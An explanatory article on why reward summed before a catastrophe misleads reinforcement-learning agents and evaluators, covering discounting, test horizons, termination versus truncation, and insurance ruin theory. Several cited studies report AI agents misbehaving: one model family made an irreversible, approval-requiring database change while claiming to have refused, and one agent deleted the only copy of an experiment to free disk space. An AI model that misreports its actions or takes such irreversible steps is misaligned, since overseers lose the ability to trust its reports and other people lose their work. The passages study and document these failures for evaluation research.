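# Why reward accumulated before a catastrophe misleads learning agents and human evaluators

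## Reward, return, horizon and ruin

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, that grades the result, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of its future rewards. People often judge fund managers, drivers and machines similarly, by adding up their results so far. This total is a poor guide when one possible outcome ends the process permanently, because a strategy that is certain to fail eventually can still earn more than every alternative until it does.

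*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 time steps, so a completed trip earns 90 points. But this route leads through a crowd, and every trip carries a 1% risk that somebody there will wreck the robot for good. The safe route around the crowd takes 20 time steps and earns 80 points. If a trip that ends in destruction earns nothing, the direct route averages about 89 points a trip, more than the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed with probability 1, while a robot on the safe route can keep earning 80 points a trip indefinitely.

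### Policy, reward, return and horizon

A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each situation. The two policies here are "always go direct" and "always go round". A policy can also depend on circumstances, as in "go direct before dawn, when the square is empty".

Reward is the number the agent receives at each step as a measure of how well it did. Treating each trip as one step is simplest, since the 90 and the 80 already account for travel time. The choice of unit does matter, though, because in a shift of fixed length the robot on the direct route makes twice as many trips, which doubles both its deliveries and its encounters with the crowd.

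The return, or cumulative reward, is the sum of rewards over a run, which is one robot's history from its first trip to its last. Ten completed direct trips give a return of 900, and ten safe ones give 800. The standard objective in reinforcement learning is to choose the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

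The horizon is the number of steps over which the evaluator counts reward. A trial of 50 trips has a horizon of 50, even if the owner plans to use the robot for thousands. Two people watching the same robot can therefore apply different horizons. Murphy notes that when an interaction could go on forever, the average reward per step replaces the sum.

Many learning algorithms gradually give later rewards less weight instead of ignoring everything after a cutoff. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. At a discount factor of 0.99, the 90 points of the hundred-and-first trip count for about 33 when the robot sets out on its first. Murphy interprets the discount factor as an assumption about survival, so 0.99 means assuming a 1% chance at every step that the interaction ends at the next. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple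 Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) derives this link, following earlier work by Sozou. A known, constant risk per step implies exactly this kind of discounting, and uncertainty about the size of the risk implies discount curves of other shapes.

A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of future reward at the same rate on both routes, as if the danger were the same whichever one the robot took. Only the direct route leads through the crowd, so the discount factor does not account for that danger. Heavy discounting even favours the direct route, because it gives less weight to the later deliveries that destruction would prevent.

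### Ruin, hazard and exposure

Ruin is a catastrophe after which the process cannot recover and produces no more reward. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the examples of a gambler who loses an entire fortune and so cannot return to the game, and a species that has gone extinct. In reinforcement learning terms, a destroyed robot has entered an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives zero reward.

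A trap is a slightly broader concept. It is a state, or set of states, that an agent cannot leave once it enters, whether or not it still collects reward there. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents under irreversible conditions, includes a physical example in which a moving point must travel down a corridor past a sink that pulls harder than the point can push. A setting from 0 to 1 widens the sink but leaves a clear path to the goal, so experimenters can vary how hard it is to recover from a mistake without making the task itself harder.

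Ruin differs in kind from a large loss. Suppose the crowd knocked the robot over instead of destroying it, on the same 1% of trips, and each repair deducted 500 points. The direct route would then average about 84 points a trip, still more than the safe route's 80, and on average it would stay ahead however long the robot worked. Each repair would have to deduct 910 points for the two routes to be equal. A recoverable loss can be averaged over trips in this way because its size is fixed. The loss from destruction includes every delivery the robot would still have made, so it is far larger with five thousand trips left than with five.

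Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm from ruin as effectively infinite, so that no gain can offset it. That premise has some appeal for the collapse of whole societies or ecosystems, which is their concern. The case against the robot's direct route doesn't require it, because the finite loss from the robot's destruction is enough to make that route the worse policy over a long working life.

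Training can blur the difference between the two kinds of loss. In what Murphy calls an episodic task, the interaction ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and a new episode may then start from a fresh initial state. If each trip is its own episode, a simulator puts a new robot at the depot after every accident, which doesn't happen on the street. In the simulator, destruction therefore loses only one delivery, as a fall would, and the direct route scores higher, 89 to 80, however many episodes the training includes.

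Hazard is the probability of ruin in one step, given survival so far. In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022), it is the probability that a patient who is alive now dies within the next time step, and it depends on both the patient's condition and the treatment. The robot's hazard is 1% on the direct route and zero on the safe one. The chance that a new robot taking the direct route is ruined on exactly its hundredth trip is under 0.4%, because it has to last that long first (about 37% of robots complete a hundred trips), but for a robot that sets out on a hundredth trip, the hazard is still 1%.

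Exposure is the number of steps, runs or miles in which ruin could have happened. Fifty trips through the crowd count as fifty exposures, while trips around it don't count. Exposure also adds up across robots. The chance that ten robots all complete ten direct trips is the same as the chance that one robot completes a hundred. Taleb and colleagues stress that a risk of one in ten thousand seems reasonable once, and seems reasonable again the next time for the same reason, but with enough exposures the probability of ruin approaches 1. This holds as long as the hazard does not shrink towards zero as exposures accumulate.

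### Four ways to misjudge the robot

An evaluator who ranks the direct route first may have made any of four errors, and fixing one often does not fix the others.

Reward may be counted over too short a period. Over a few trips the direct route has the higher expected return, and the ranking reverses only when the test is long enough. Someone with a short horizon can therefore know the hazard exactly, add correctly and still choose the policy that loses over the robot's working life. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) has an example with the same structure. An agent can cross thin ice in 10 units of time, but half the time it falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at 50. Crossing therefore takes 30 units on average, against 20 for a detour. If the episode ended at 25, crossing would average 17.5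 units and appear better than the detour, although the risk of falling through would be the same.

An average over many runs may stand in for the fate of one. A large fleet on the direct route can show a healthy average for dozens of trips, although no robot in it is having an average time: each is either earning 90 points a trip or earning nothing. (Mathematicians call a process ergodic when its average over many runs equals its average along one long run, and the direct route fails that condition.)

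Chowdhury and colleagues built their ice example to expose a related fault in planning software. Some planners choose actions with a learned model that predicts a single future for each plan. Training by squared error pushes that prediction towards the mean of the possible futures. The mean of crossing and falling is an in-between state that never occurs, so the planner walks onto the ice without having considered a fall. Chowdhury and colleagues' planner instead samples eight futures, scores each one separately, counting the effect of a fall on the rest of the episode, and then averages the scores. Averaging misleads when it is done before the loss from a fall is counted, or when someone who owns one robot relies on an average across many robots.

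Destroyed robots may drop out of the data. An analyst who uses only the logs of robots that returned to the depot will find 90 points a trip and no record of the crowd. A longer test does not help, because more robots go missing and the logs of those that return still show 90.

Evaluators of software agents may also be tempted to leave out runs that crash. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, includes an agent system whose added completion check crashed in 31 of 120 final runs. The published scores include every run, and the system scored below its baseline. The crashed runs averaged about 6 points out of 100 and account for most of that gap. On the other 89 runs, the system scored 48.75 and the baseline 42.34 on the same tasks, so excluding the crashes would have made the system look better than its baseline.

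The bias can also arise unintentionally. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that an agent that struggles with a game plays for longer, which gives a service failure more time to interrupt it. Replacing only the interrupted runs would therefore tend to discard the bad ones, so the experimenters reran the whole block of 25 games when a host machine rebooted. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, notes that "crashes are often results" and recommends fixing the exclusion rules before the experiment and reporting how many runs they removed.

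Finally, ruin may be too rare to appear in the test. Ten trips through the crowd will most likely pass without incident, and an evaluator who does not know the hazard may then estimate it at zero. More exposure, including many short runs, can fix this problem, but adding short runs does not correct a count that stops too early.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often a single clean run hides a risk of damage from AI agents with write access to a company's database. Across 2,128 runs with nine models, no combination of model and task did damage on every run. In the development pool, a single run of a combination capable of damage came out clean 80% of the time, though that figure rests on only 13 combinations. The held-out pool gave 57.5% on five combinations, too few by the study's own standard to count as confirmation. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the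 study, did damage in 5 of 32 runs on the one task where it did any, so a single check would have missed the problem 84% of the time. The robot's hazard is much rarer, at 1% per trip through the crowd, so a single trip misses it 99% of the time. At that rate, even the eight futures sampled on the thin ice would usually contain no destruction, although eight are ample when a fall is as likely as not.

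### Harm outside the reward

An evaluator could avoid all four errors and still misjudge the robot, because its reward covers only deliveries and time. Suppose someone smashes the robot, its battery catches fire, and the fire injures people in the crowd. The reward for that trip is zero, the same as if the robot had broken without hurting anyone. Extending the horizon or keeping every log would not help, because the reward does not include injuries.

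Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found real cases among 2,518 runs of AI agents working on software, computer use and science. In one, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The run counts as solved, even though the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment and weeks of computation were lost. Rahman and colleagues compare this kind of scoring to judging a household robot on whether it made the coffee while ignoring that it set the kitchen on fire. The loss was irreversible, but it fell on somebody else and did not stop the agent from earning more reward, so a definition of ruin based on the agent's own earnings does not capture it.

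Reading the agent's own account may not help either. Khurdi found one family of models that made an irreversible change requiring approval while claiming to have refused. Graders who read the transcripts would have marked those runs as safe. Khurdi caught them by comparing the database before and after each run and checking any changes against a list of damaging ones for that task. This method requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as damage, and it misses harm that doesn't change the database.

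Taleb and colleagues similarly distinguish a person's choice to risk everything they own, which they regard as largely a matter of individual preference, from a policymaker's decision that could ruin a whole society. The robot's owner may reasonably accept the loss of a robot for faster deliveries, but the people in the crowd have not agreed to any risk, and their injuries would not lower the robot's return.

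## How the length of a test decides which policy wins

The delivery robot's direct route earns more reward per trip, but the safe route earns more over a long working life, so the ranking must reverse at some number of trips. That number is the crossover horizon, the test length at which a safe policy's expected return overtakes that of a riskier policy that earns reward faster. An evaluator who knows how much reward each policy earns and how large the hazard is can calculate this horizon before running any test.

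### Deriving the crossover horizon

Suppose a risky policy earns r at every step it reaches and then faces a hazard h, while a safe policy earns a smaller amount s at every step and never fails. The risky policy collects its first reward for certain, its second with probability 1 − h, its third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. Over T steps these terms form a geometric series, and the expected return is

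r × (1 − (1 − h)^T) / h

The safe policy's return, sT, grows in proportion to the test's length T, while the risky policy's return levels off and never exceeds r/h.

With r = 2, s = 1 and h = 0.01, the risky policy has an expected return of about 19 after 10 steps, compared with 10 for the safe policy. Its lead grows until step 69, when it peaks at about 31 points, because until then the risky policy has a better than even chance of surviving to earn twice the safe policy's reward on each step. The lead then shrinks, and the safe policy moves ahead at 160 steps. By 1,000 steps, the safe policy has a return of 1,000, while the risky policy's expected return is just under 200.

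Halving the hazard roughly doubles the number of steps a test must run before the safe policy overtakes the risky one. At a hazard of 0.1%, this takes about 1,595 steps. In a 160-step test at that hazard, the risky policy scores 296 points and the safe policy scores 160.

Few real policies are perfectly safe. If the safe policy has a hazard of 0.1% of its own, its return levels off too, at 1,000 points, and the crossover moves from 160 steps to 185. With a hazard of 0.6% it would level off at about 167, below the risky policy's 200, and would never catch up. (For bets that compound, the riskier one can stay ahead in expected value at every horizon, so a longer test doesn't correct the ranking.)

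### The robot's two crossovers

For the direct route, r is 89.1 points, the average per trip once the lost delivery is counted. After 22 trips, the direct route has an expected return of 1,767 points, compared with 1,760 for the safe route. After 23, the safe route leads by about one point.

Testing one robot for 23 trips will usually still give the wrong answer, though. In 82% of 20-trip tests, the robot survives and the direct route scores 1,800 points against the safe route's 1,600. The direct route's expected return falls behind at 23 trips because a minority of robots have lost a great deal, while most are still well ahead. A single robot on the direct route is more likely than not to outscore one on the safe route until the test reaches 77 trips.

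Those figures assume that both robots make the same number of trips. If they instead work for the same length of time, the robot on the direct route in Baumann and colleagues' example makes twice as many trips, each taking 10 time steps. The direct route then yields more than twice as much reward per time step, and the ranking reverses only after about 190 direct trips, or 1,900 time steps. By then, about 85% of the robots on the direct route have been lost.

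Whether to measure a test in trips or steps depends on what is limited. If the owner has a fixed number of parcels, trips matter, and finishing early is worth nothing beyond the points already in the reward. If more parcels are always waiting, the robot's time is limited, so steps matter. A test can favor the wrong policy when it uses one unit and the deployment uses the other. For example, the safe route comes out well ahead in a 100-trip comparison, but an owner who then runs the robots in 1,000-step shifts and scraps them afterwards would have earned more from the direct route.

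### Discounting as an added hazard

Many training algorithms have no fixed T and use a discount factor, γ, instead. A reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k, and the risky policy survives to collect it with probability (1 − h)^k, so every step of delay multiplies its expected value by γ(1 − h). Over an unlimited run the risky policy is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − h)) and the safe one s / (1 − γ). The risky policy wins when

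r/s > 1 + γh / (1 − γ)

At a hazard of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.99 for a discount factor of 0.99 and 10.99 for 0.999. A policy that earns twice as much reward per step therefore wins narrowly at 0.99 and loses badly at 0.999, although the policies and the hazard are the same.

A discount factor works like a chance of survival at each step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that the match is exact when something outside the agent's control ends the run with the same probability at every step. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore adds an imaginary 1% hazard to both policies. The risky policy's real 1% hazard roughly doubles its total hazard, so it has to earn about twice as much reward per step to match the safe policy. At 0.999, the imaginary hazard is 0.1%, so the real 1% makes the risky policy's total hazard eleven times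 as large, and it has to earn about eleven times as much per step.

The route an algorithm prefers also depends on the time unit of its discount factor, so the number alone isn't enough to predict the choice. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trip, the safe route is worth 8,000 points and the direct route about 4,480. If it is 0.99 per time step instead, the direct route is worth roughly twice as much as the safe one.

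So far the hazard has been known, but Fedus and colleagues consider the case where it isn't. If the agent's belief about the hazard follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), which falls more slowly than any exponential. Using this curve in the example above, with the mean hazard still at 1%, moves the crossover from 160 steps to about 250. The policies that survive longest tend to be those whose hazard turned out to be low, and they keep the average return up. When policies are scored by expected return, uncertainty about a danger can therefore favour the risky policy, although most people would want it to favour the safe one.

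The long-run average criterion is the limit of undiscounted total reward divided by the number of steps, as the number of steps goes to infinity. The safe policy's average is s, while the risky policy's is zero for any positive hazard and any finite reward per step, because it collects a finite total before the catastrophe and nothing afterward.

Blackwell optimality connects the two criteria. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor above some critical value. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the classical theorem that, with finitely many states and actions, such a policy exists and also maximises the long-run average. The discount factors below 1 divide into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. In the two-policy example there are two segments, which meet at 1/1.01, or about 0.9901.

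| Risky policy's pay relative to the safe one (hazard 1%) | Test length at which the safe policy leads | Discount factor above which the safe policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 21 steps | 0.909 |
| 1.5 times | 89 steps | 0.980 |
| 2 times | 160 steps | 0.990 |
| 5 times | 497 steps | 0.9975 |
| 10 times | 1,000 steps | 0.9989 |

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to any finite collection of problems, where some single discount factor is close enough to 1 for all of them. How close it must be depends on the hazard. If the risky policy earns double the reward and its hazard is one in a million, the discount factor has to exceed 0.999999, and someone who doesn't know the hazard can't tell that 0.9999 is too low.

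The average criterion's weakness is that it ignores any finite stretch of time. A policy that works well for a thousand years and then fails scores zero, the same as one that fails on the first day. If every available policy has some hazard that never goes away, they all score zero, and only a finite horizon or a discount factor can distinguish them.

### Penalties for harm, and rewards below zero

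An evaluator can also subtract a penalty P for the catastrophe itself, in addition to the lost future reward. The risky policy's expected reward per step then falls from r to r − hP, and the formulas are otherwise unchanged. With r = 2 and a 1% hazard, a penalty of 50 lowers the expected reward per step to 1.5 and moves the crossover from 160 steps to 89. A penalty of 100 removes the risky policy's lead at every horizon. For the robot, the penalty that does this is 910 points, the same as for a fall that can be repaired.

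The discount factor determines how large a penalty is needed to make the policy that earns double the reward lose. At a discount factor of 0.99, where that policy was barely winning without a penalty, a little over 1 is enough. At 0.9, the penalty must be over 91. An algorithm that discounts heavily gives little weight to the future rewards lost in a catastrophe, so the penalty has to account for nearly all of the policy's disadvantage.

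The problem is much worse when failure comes long after the mistake that causes it, because the penalty for failure is discounted. If failure comes 100 steps after the mistake, the penalty must be 2.7 times as large to have the same effect at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 38,000 times as large at 0.9. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that can pass a point of no return, after which failure is certain but has not happened yet. It proves that any penalty above some finite size makes the best policy avoid failure wherever possible. The paper adds that this minimum is often impossible to compute, and that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration or numerical trouble in practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) instead makes each unsafe state lead only back to itself, with a fixed penalty at every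 step. Its proof also needs a limit on how many steps can pass between an unsafe action and the unsafe state.

All of this assumes that staying alive is worth something. When the reward per step is negative, ruin stops the losses. Suppose the owner subtracts 100 points from every trip the robot attempts. If no robot could be destroyed, the ranking of the two routes would stay the same, because both would lose the same amount. With the crowd in place, the safe route earns −20 on every trip forever, while the direct route averages −10.9 per trip until the robot is destroyed and zero afterward. The direct route wins at every horizon, and its margin grows with the length of the test.

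Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved the general version for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. They define death as the end of all observations and actions, and show that it is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided it has an alternative with positive value. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to switch the agent from avoiding death to seeking it.

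Ordinary training can also reward an agent for ending an episode early. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a small example in which an agent loses 1 point per step and is supposed to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe state. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for any other step, the best policy can be to head straight for it. A penalty larger than 2 reverses that. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a simulated pendulum that is penalized at every moment has a locally best strategy of moving out of bounds to end the episode. The usual remedies are a penalty for ending early or an "alive bonus" for each step survived, though an agent can collect the bonus by standing still.

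### Termination and truncation

A training run terminates when the process itself ends, for example because the robot is smashed in the crowd. It is truncated when the observer stops watching before then, such as when someone switches off a working robot after 50 trips.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, explains why code has to distinguish termination from truncation. Most algorithms learn to estimate each state's value, meaning the discounted reward still to come. They update the estimate by adding the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state, a step called bootstrapping. After a termination no more reward can come, so the next state's value is set to zero. After a truncation the rewards would have continued, so the code uses its estimate for the next state. The paper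 gives the example of a car race. If the finish line is a termination, a car can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If it is a truncation, the best policy is to drive as though the race went on. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, did not clearly separate the two signals.

One line of code can change which route the robot learns to take. If the programmer records destruction as a truncation, and the code fills in the value of a robot back at the depot, the direct route looks better than it is, just as it does in a simulator that replaces every broken robot. At a discount factor of 0.99 per trip, it appears to be worth 8,910 points, against 8,000 for the safe route, so the robot learns to take it. The opposite mistake is to record the end of a short trial as a termination. Training then counts no reward beyond the cutoff,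 and the direct route wins again if the cutoff is below the crossover horizon.

*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) describes both problems in model racing cars that could reverse away from a wall and carry on. Standard code treats each collision as a termination, so it ignores all the driving after recovery. This adds what the paper calls a "hidden collision penalty", which is not part of the reward and is larger the faster the car recovers. Treating a collision as a time-out and ignoring the seconds lost penalizes collisions too little. On three simulated tracks, every evaluation run of cars trained this way ended in a collision, compared with 70% to 87% of runs for cars trained with the standard code.

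Honda and colleagues' method discounts the value after recovery by the time the recovery took, and its collision rates were 3%, 30% and 33%. The method also subtracts a running average from the rewards to stabilise learning. Without that step, the collision rates were 50%, 97% and 93%, so the correction for recovery time doesn't account for all of the gain. The method also assumes that the car can always recover.

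An emergency stop is harder to classify because it ends the run but comes from outside the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested this with a simulated lunar lander. They set the penalty for being stopped to zero, so further training should have left the lander's policy unchanged. When the code recorded each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops anyway, and its rate of successful landings fell sharply. They recommend recording the stop as a truncation and putting any penalty in the reward, where the designer can control its size.

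Similar errors affect how researchers judge policies. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a "truncation bias" in robot tests, where a policy looks worse than it is if the evaluator assumes that a run which timed out would never have reached its goal. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes tests for learning algorithms that wrongly give final states a value of zero. One task gives a reward of +1 per step and another gives −1, and the agent can end the episode early in both. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well on the second task and badly on the first, so a researcher who ran only the second would wrongly conclude that the algorithm had learned well.

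### The time-limit experiments

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018), the standard reference on the subject, distinguishes tasks that end at a fixed time from tasks that have a time limit only for convenience in training. It shows that the code in common use at the time handled both badly.

Experiments on tasks with a real deadline compared agents that could see the time remaining with agents that could not. In the simplest task, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but jumping lands it in a trap where it loses 1 point per step for the rest of the episode. The best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump. An agent that can't see the time remaining cannot learn this, and the best it can do is never jump. In another task, a car waits behind a slow queue. Staying in line gives it a 50% chance of advancing,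 while overtaking gives it an 80% chance of advancing and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. Agents that could see the time adjusted how often they overtook to the time and distance left, whereas agents that couldn't settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot with a limit of 300 time steps, an agent that could track the time remaining learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The dive gains distance, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued.

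The delivery robot also has a reason to take more risk near the end of a test. If it knows that it will make exactly 50 trips, its best plan is to go round the crowd on the first 39 and take the direct route on the last 11. The direct route earns an extra 9.1 points a trip but carries a 1% chance of losing all later earnings, so it becomes worthwhile once fewer than 910 points remain to be earned. An agent that knows when the test ends can therefore behave safely for most of it without having learned anything that would keep it safe near the end of the next test.

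For tasks without a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues kept the short training episodes and bootstrapped at each cutoff. The hopping robot trained on 200-step episodes and learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. A second agent, trained in 50-step episodes to push a cube to a series of targets, far outperformed the standard version over 1,000 steps.

These results show that a long horizon doesn't always require long episodes. But Pardo and colleagues point out that they depend on good value estimates, which need enough exploration. A clumsy hopping robot falls over constantly, so even 200-step episodes include many falls to learn from. If nothing goes wrong in any training episode, the bootstrapped value at the cutoff won't reflect the risk that something will go wrong later.

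### Current practice

Training software now routinely distinguishes termination from truncation. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for working out which actions deserve credit for later rewards, uses a value of zero after a termination and a supplied estimate after a truncation, and carries neither into the next episode.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many steps to run past an artificial time limit when there is no good estimate yet of the remaining return. If no reward exceeds r_max in size and the acceptable error is τ, the number of extra steps is ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ, rounded up. For an error of 1% of the largest possible return, that is 459 extra steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. The calculation guarantees accuracy only for the discounted return, so if the discount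 factor is below the critical value, a more accurate estimate still ranks the risky policy first.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) changes the discount factor. It gives every action a continuation probability, α, which is 1 when the action breaks no limit and falls exponentially with the size of any violation. The code multiplies both the reward and the discount factor by α, so a violation reduces the immediate reward and the weight given to later rewards. For the robot, α would be 0.99 on the direct route and 1 on the safe one. The direct route would then have a reward of 89.1 and a discount factor of 0.9801, which gives the correct value of about 4,480 points. Unlike an ordinary discount factor, this one is lower only on the hazardous route.

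The method corresponds to requiring that the policy survive, with at least a chosen probability, until a random stopping time whose distribution is set by the discount factor. Adding a constant bonus to every step's reward strengthens the incentive to survive, because only a surviving policy keeps collecting it. Negative rewards would have the opposite effect, because a violation would stop further losses, so the theory assumes that rewards are never negative. For benchmark tasks that include negative rewards, Milosevic and colleagues add a fixed positive amount to each reward during training.

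The main test was walking in simulated human bodies, with limits on speed, ground forces, joint torques and muscle use. After a violation, the simulation continued but the agent got no credit for later reward. On the largest model, which had 90 muscles, the method came within two percentage points of a specialised earlier technique on a measure of how closely the gait matches real people's. It reached its best score after 21 million training steps rather than 90 million, though each method had only three training runs.

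Results were more mixed on eight standard safety tasks, which set a budget for total violations. In one task, where a car has to press buttons, a version of the method with fixed settings either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward. Milosevic and colleagues explain that this can happen because two policies can have the same survival probability while one accumulates far more violations than the other. They also state that the method discourages dangerous actions without prohibiting them and offers no guarantee for any single step. The method also relies on violation signals the designer chose in advance, so a danger that gives no signal leaves α at 1 and the horizon at full length.

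## Ruin theory and the firm that pays dividends until it fails

The delivery robot's hazard is 1% on every trip through the crowd, however many deliveries it has made. A business can save part of its income as a reserve against later losses. Its hazard then falls as the reserve grows, and it may have a good chance of never failing. Ruin theory, a branch of actuarial mathematics, calculates that chance. In a famous problem from the field, the business pays its profits to its owners instead of saving them, and eventual ruin is certain, as it is for the robot.

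### The gambler's ruin

The simplest case is a gambler who bets $1 at a time, winning with probability p and losing with probability q = 1 − p. The gambler stops on reaching a target of N dollars or on running out of money. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, derives the chance of reaching the target by looking at the first bet. From i dollars, a win leads to i + 1 and a loss to i − 1, so the chance of success from i is p times the chance from i + 1, plus q times the chance from i − 1. It follows that each extra dollar of starting money adds q/p times as much to the chance of success as the dollar before it. Adding up these steps gives

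(1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

when p is not one half, and i/N when it is.

A gambler who starts with $2 and has a 60% chance of winning each $1 bet has a 69% chance of reaching $4 before going broke. If the gambler never stops, the chance of avoiding ruin is 1 − (q/p)^i, where p is the chance of winning a bet, q is the chance of losing it, and i is the starting amount in dollars. Here that is 56%, which leaves a 44% chance of ruin, and most of that risk comes before the gambler has ever held $4. Starting with $10 reduces the chance of ruin to less than 2%. If p is one half or less, a gambler who never stops is certain to be ruined from any starting amount.

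These results assume that the gambler always bets $1, however rich he becomes (betting a fraction of one's wealth is a different problem). Sigman notes that the same formula describes a simple insurer that each day earns $1 and, with probability q, pays a $2 claim.

### The Cramér–Lundberg model

Real claims arrive at irregular times and vary in size. The standard model that allows for this goes back to the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg, whose 1903 work opens the survey by Albrecher and Thonhauser, *Optimality Results for Dividend Problems in Insurance*. It also bears the name of Harald Cramér, who developed Lundberg's ideas from the 1930s. The insurer's surplus at time t is

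u + ct − (all claims up to time t)

where u is the starting surplus and c is the premium income per unit of time. Claims arrive at random at an average rate λ, and their sizes are independent draws from one distribution with mean m. Ruin occurs when the surplus first falls below zero.

Unless premiums exceed average claims (c > λm), ruin is certain, as it is for a gambler with no edge. In *M8 Ruin Models*, Chen (2026) writes the premium as c = (1 + θ)λm, where the loading θ is the margin the insurer adds to cover expenses and profit. The model itself leaves out expenses, interest and reinsurance, and assumes the insurer pays every claim immediately.

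Lundberg's inequality limits the probability that ruin ever happens:

probability of ruin ≤ e^(−Ru)

R is the adjustment coefficient. Each extra unit of starting surplus multiplies the limit by e^(−R), so a larger R means a safer insurer. R is the positive solution of λ(E[e^(RX)] − 1) = cR, where X is the size of a claim and E denotes an average. At that value, the quantity e^(−R × surplus) stays constant on average. It starts at e^(−Ru), and it exceeds 1 whenever the surplus is negative. The probability that a positive quantity with an average of e^(−Ru) exceeds 1 is at most e^(−Ru), which gives the inequality.

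Suppose there is one claim per unit of time on average, the mean claim is 1, and the premium rate is 1.1. If claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, where small claims are common and large ones increasingly rare, R is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. Chen (2024), in *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance*, also gives an exact formula for exponential claims, which here becomes

probability of ruin = (1/1.1) × e^(−u/11)

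The probability of ruin is about 37% from a surplus of 10 and about 1% from a surplus of 50. Expected surplus grows by 0.1 per unit of time in both cases, so a forecast of average profit would not show which insurer is more likely to fail.

Average profit also doesn't reflect how much the claims vary. If every claim were exactly 1, the premium and the expected profit would not change, but R would be about 0.19. The probability of ruin from a surplus of 50 would be at most about 1 in 12,000.

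There is no adjustment coefficient when claims have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a large claim falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. In *Numerical Evaluation of Ruin Probabilities for a Finite Period*, Thorin and Wikstad calculated ruin probabilities for claims that follow a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, again with a mean of 1. With the same 10% loading and a surplus of 100, the probability of ruin is 48%, compared with 0.01% for exponential claims. With a surplus of 10,000, it is still 7%. They add that a mixture of five exponential distributions can approximate the Pareto claims well and still give entirely different ruin probabilities at large surpluses. An insurer could therefore use a model that closely fits its past claims and still badly misjudge how much capital it needs.

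### Ruin within a period and ruin ever

All the insurance probabilities so far are for ultimate ruin, meaning ruin at any time in the future. Finite-time ruin is ruin before a given date, so it is never more likely than ultimate ruin. Wikstad, in *Exemplification of Ruin Probabilities*, calculated both probabilities for two insurers: the one above and one whose claims roughly follow Swedish fire insurance losses from 1948 to 1951. Both insurers have a loading of 10% and a mean claim of 1.

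| Length of period, in expected claims | Exponential claims, surplus of 10 | Fire insurance claims, surplus of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 26% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 36.5% | 36% |
| No limit | 36.6% | 54% |

The insurer with exponential claims has a 0.03% chance of ruin in the first unit of time. An accountant who assumed the same hazard for 100 units would estimate a risk of about 3%, but the true figure is 26%. The first unit is unusually safe because it normally takes several claims to use up a surplus of 10. After that, the hazard rises to about 0.3% per unit of time. Beyond 100 units it averages less than 0.02% per unit, because most of the insurers still in business have built up a larger surplus. A short early record therefore covers too little time, and the time it does cover is safer than the period that follows.

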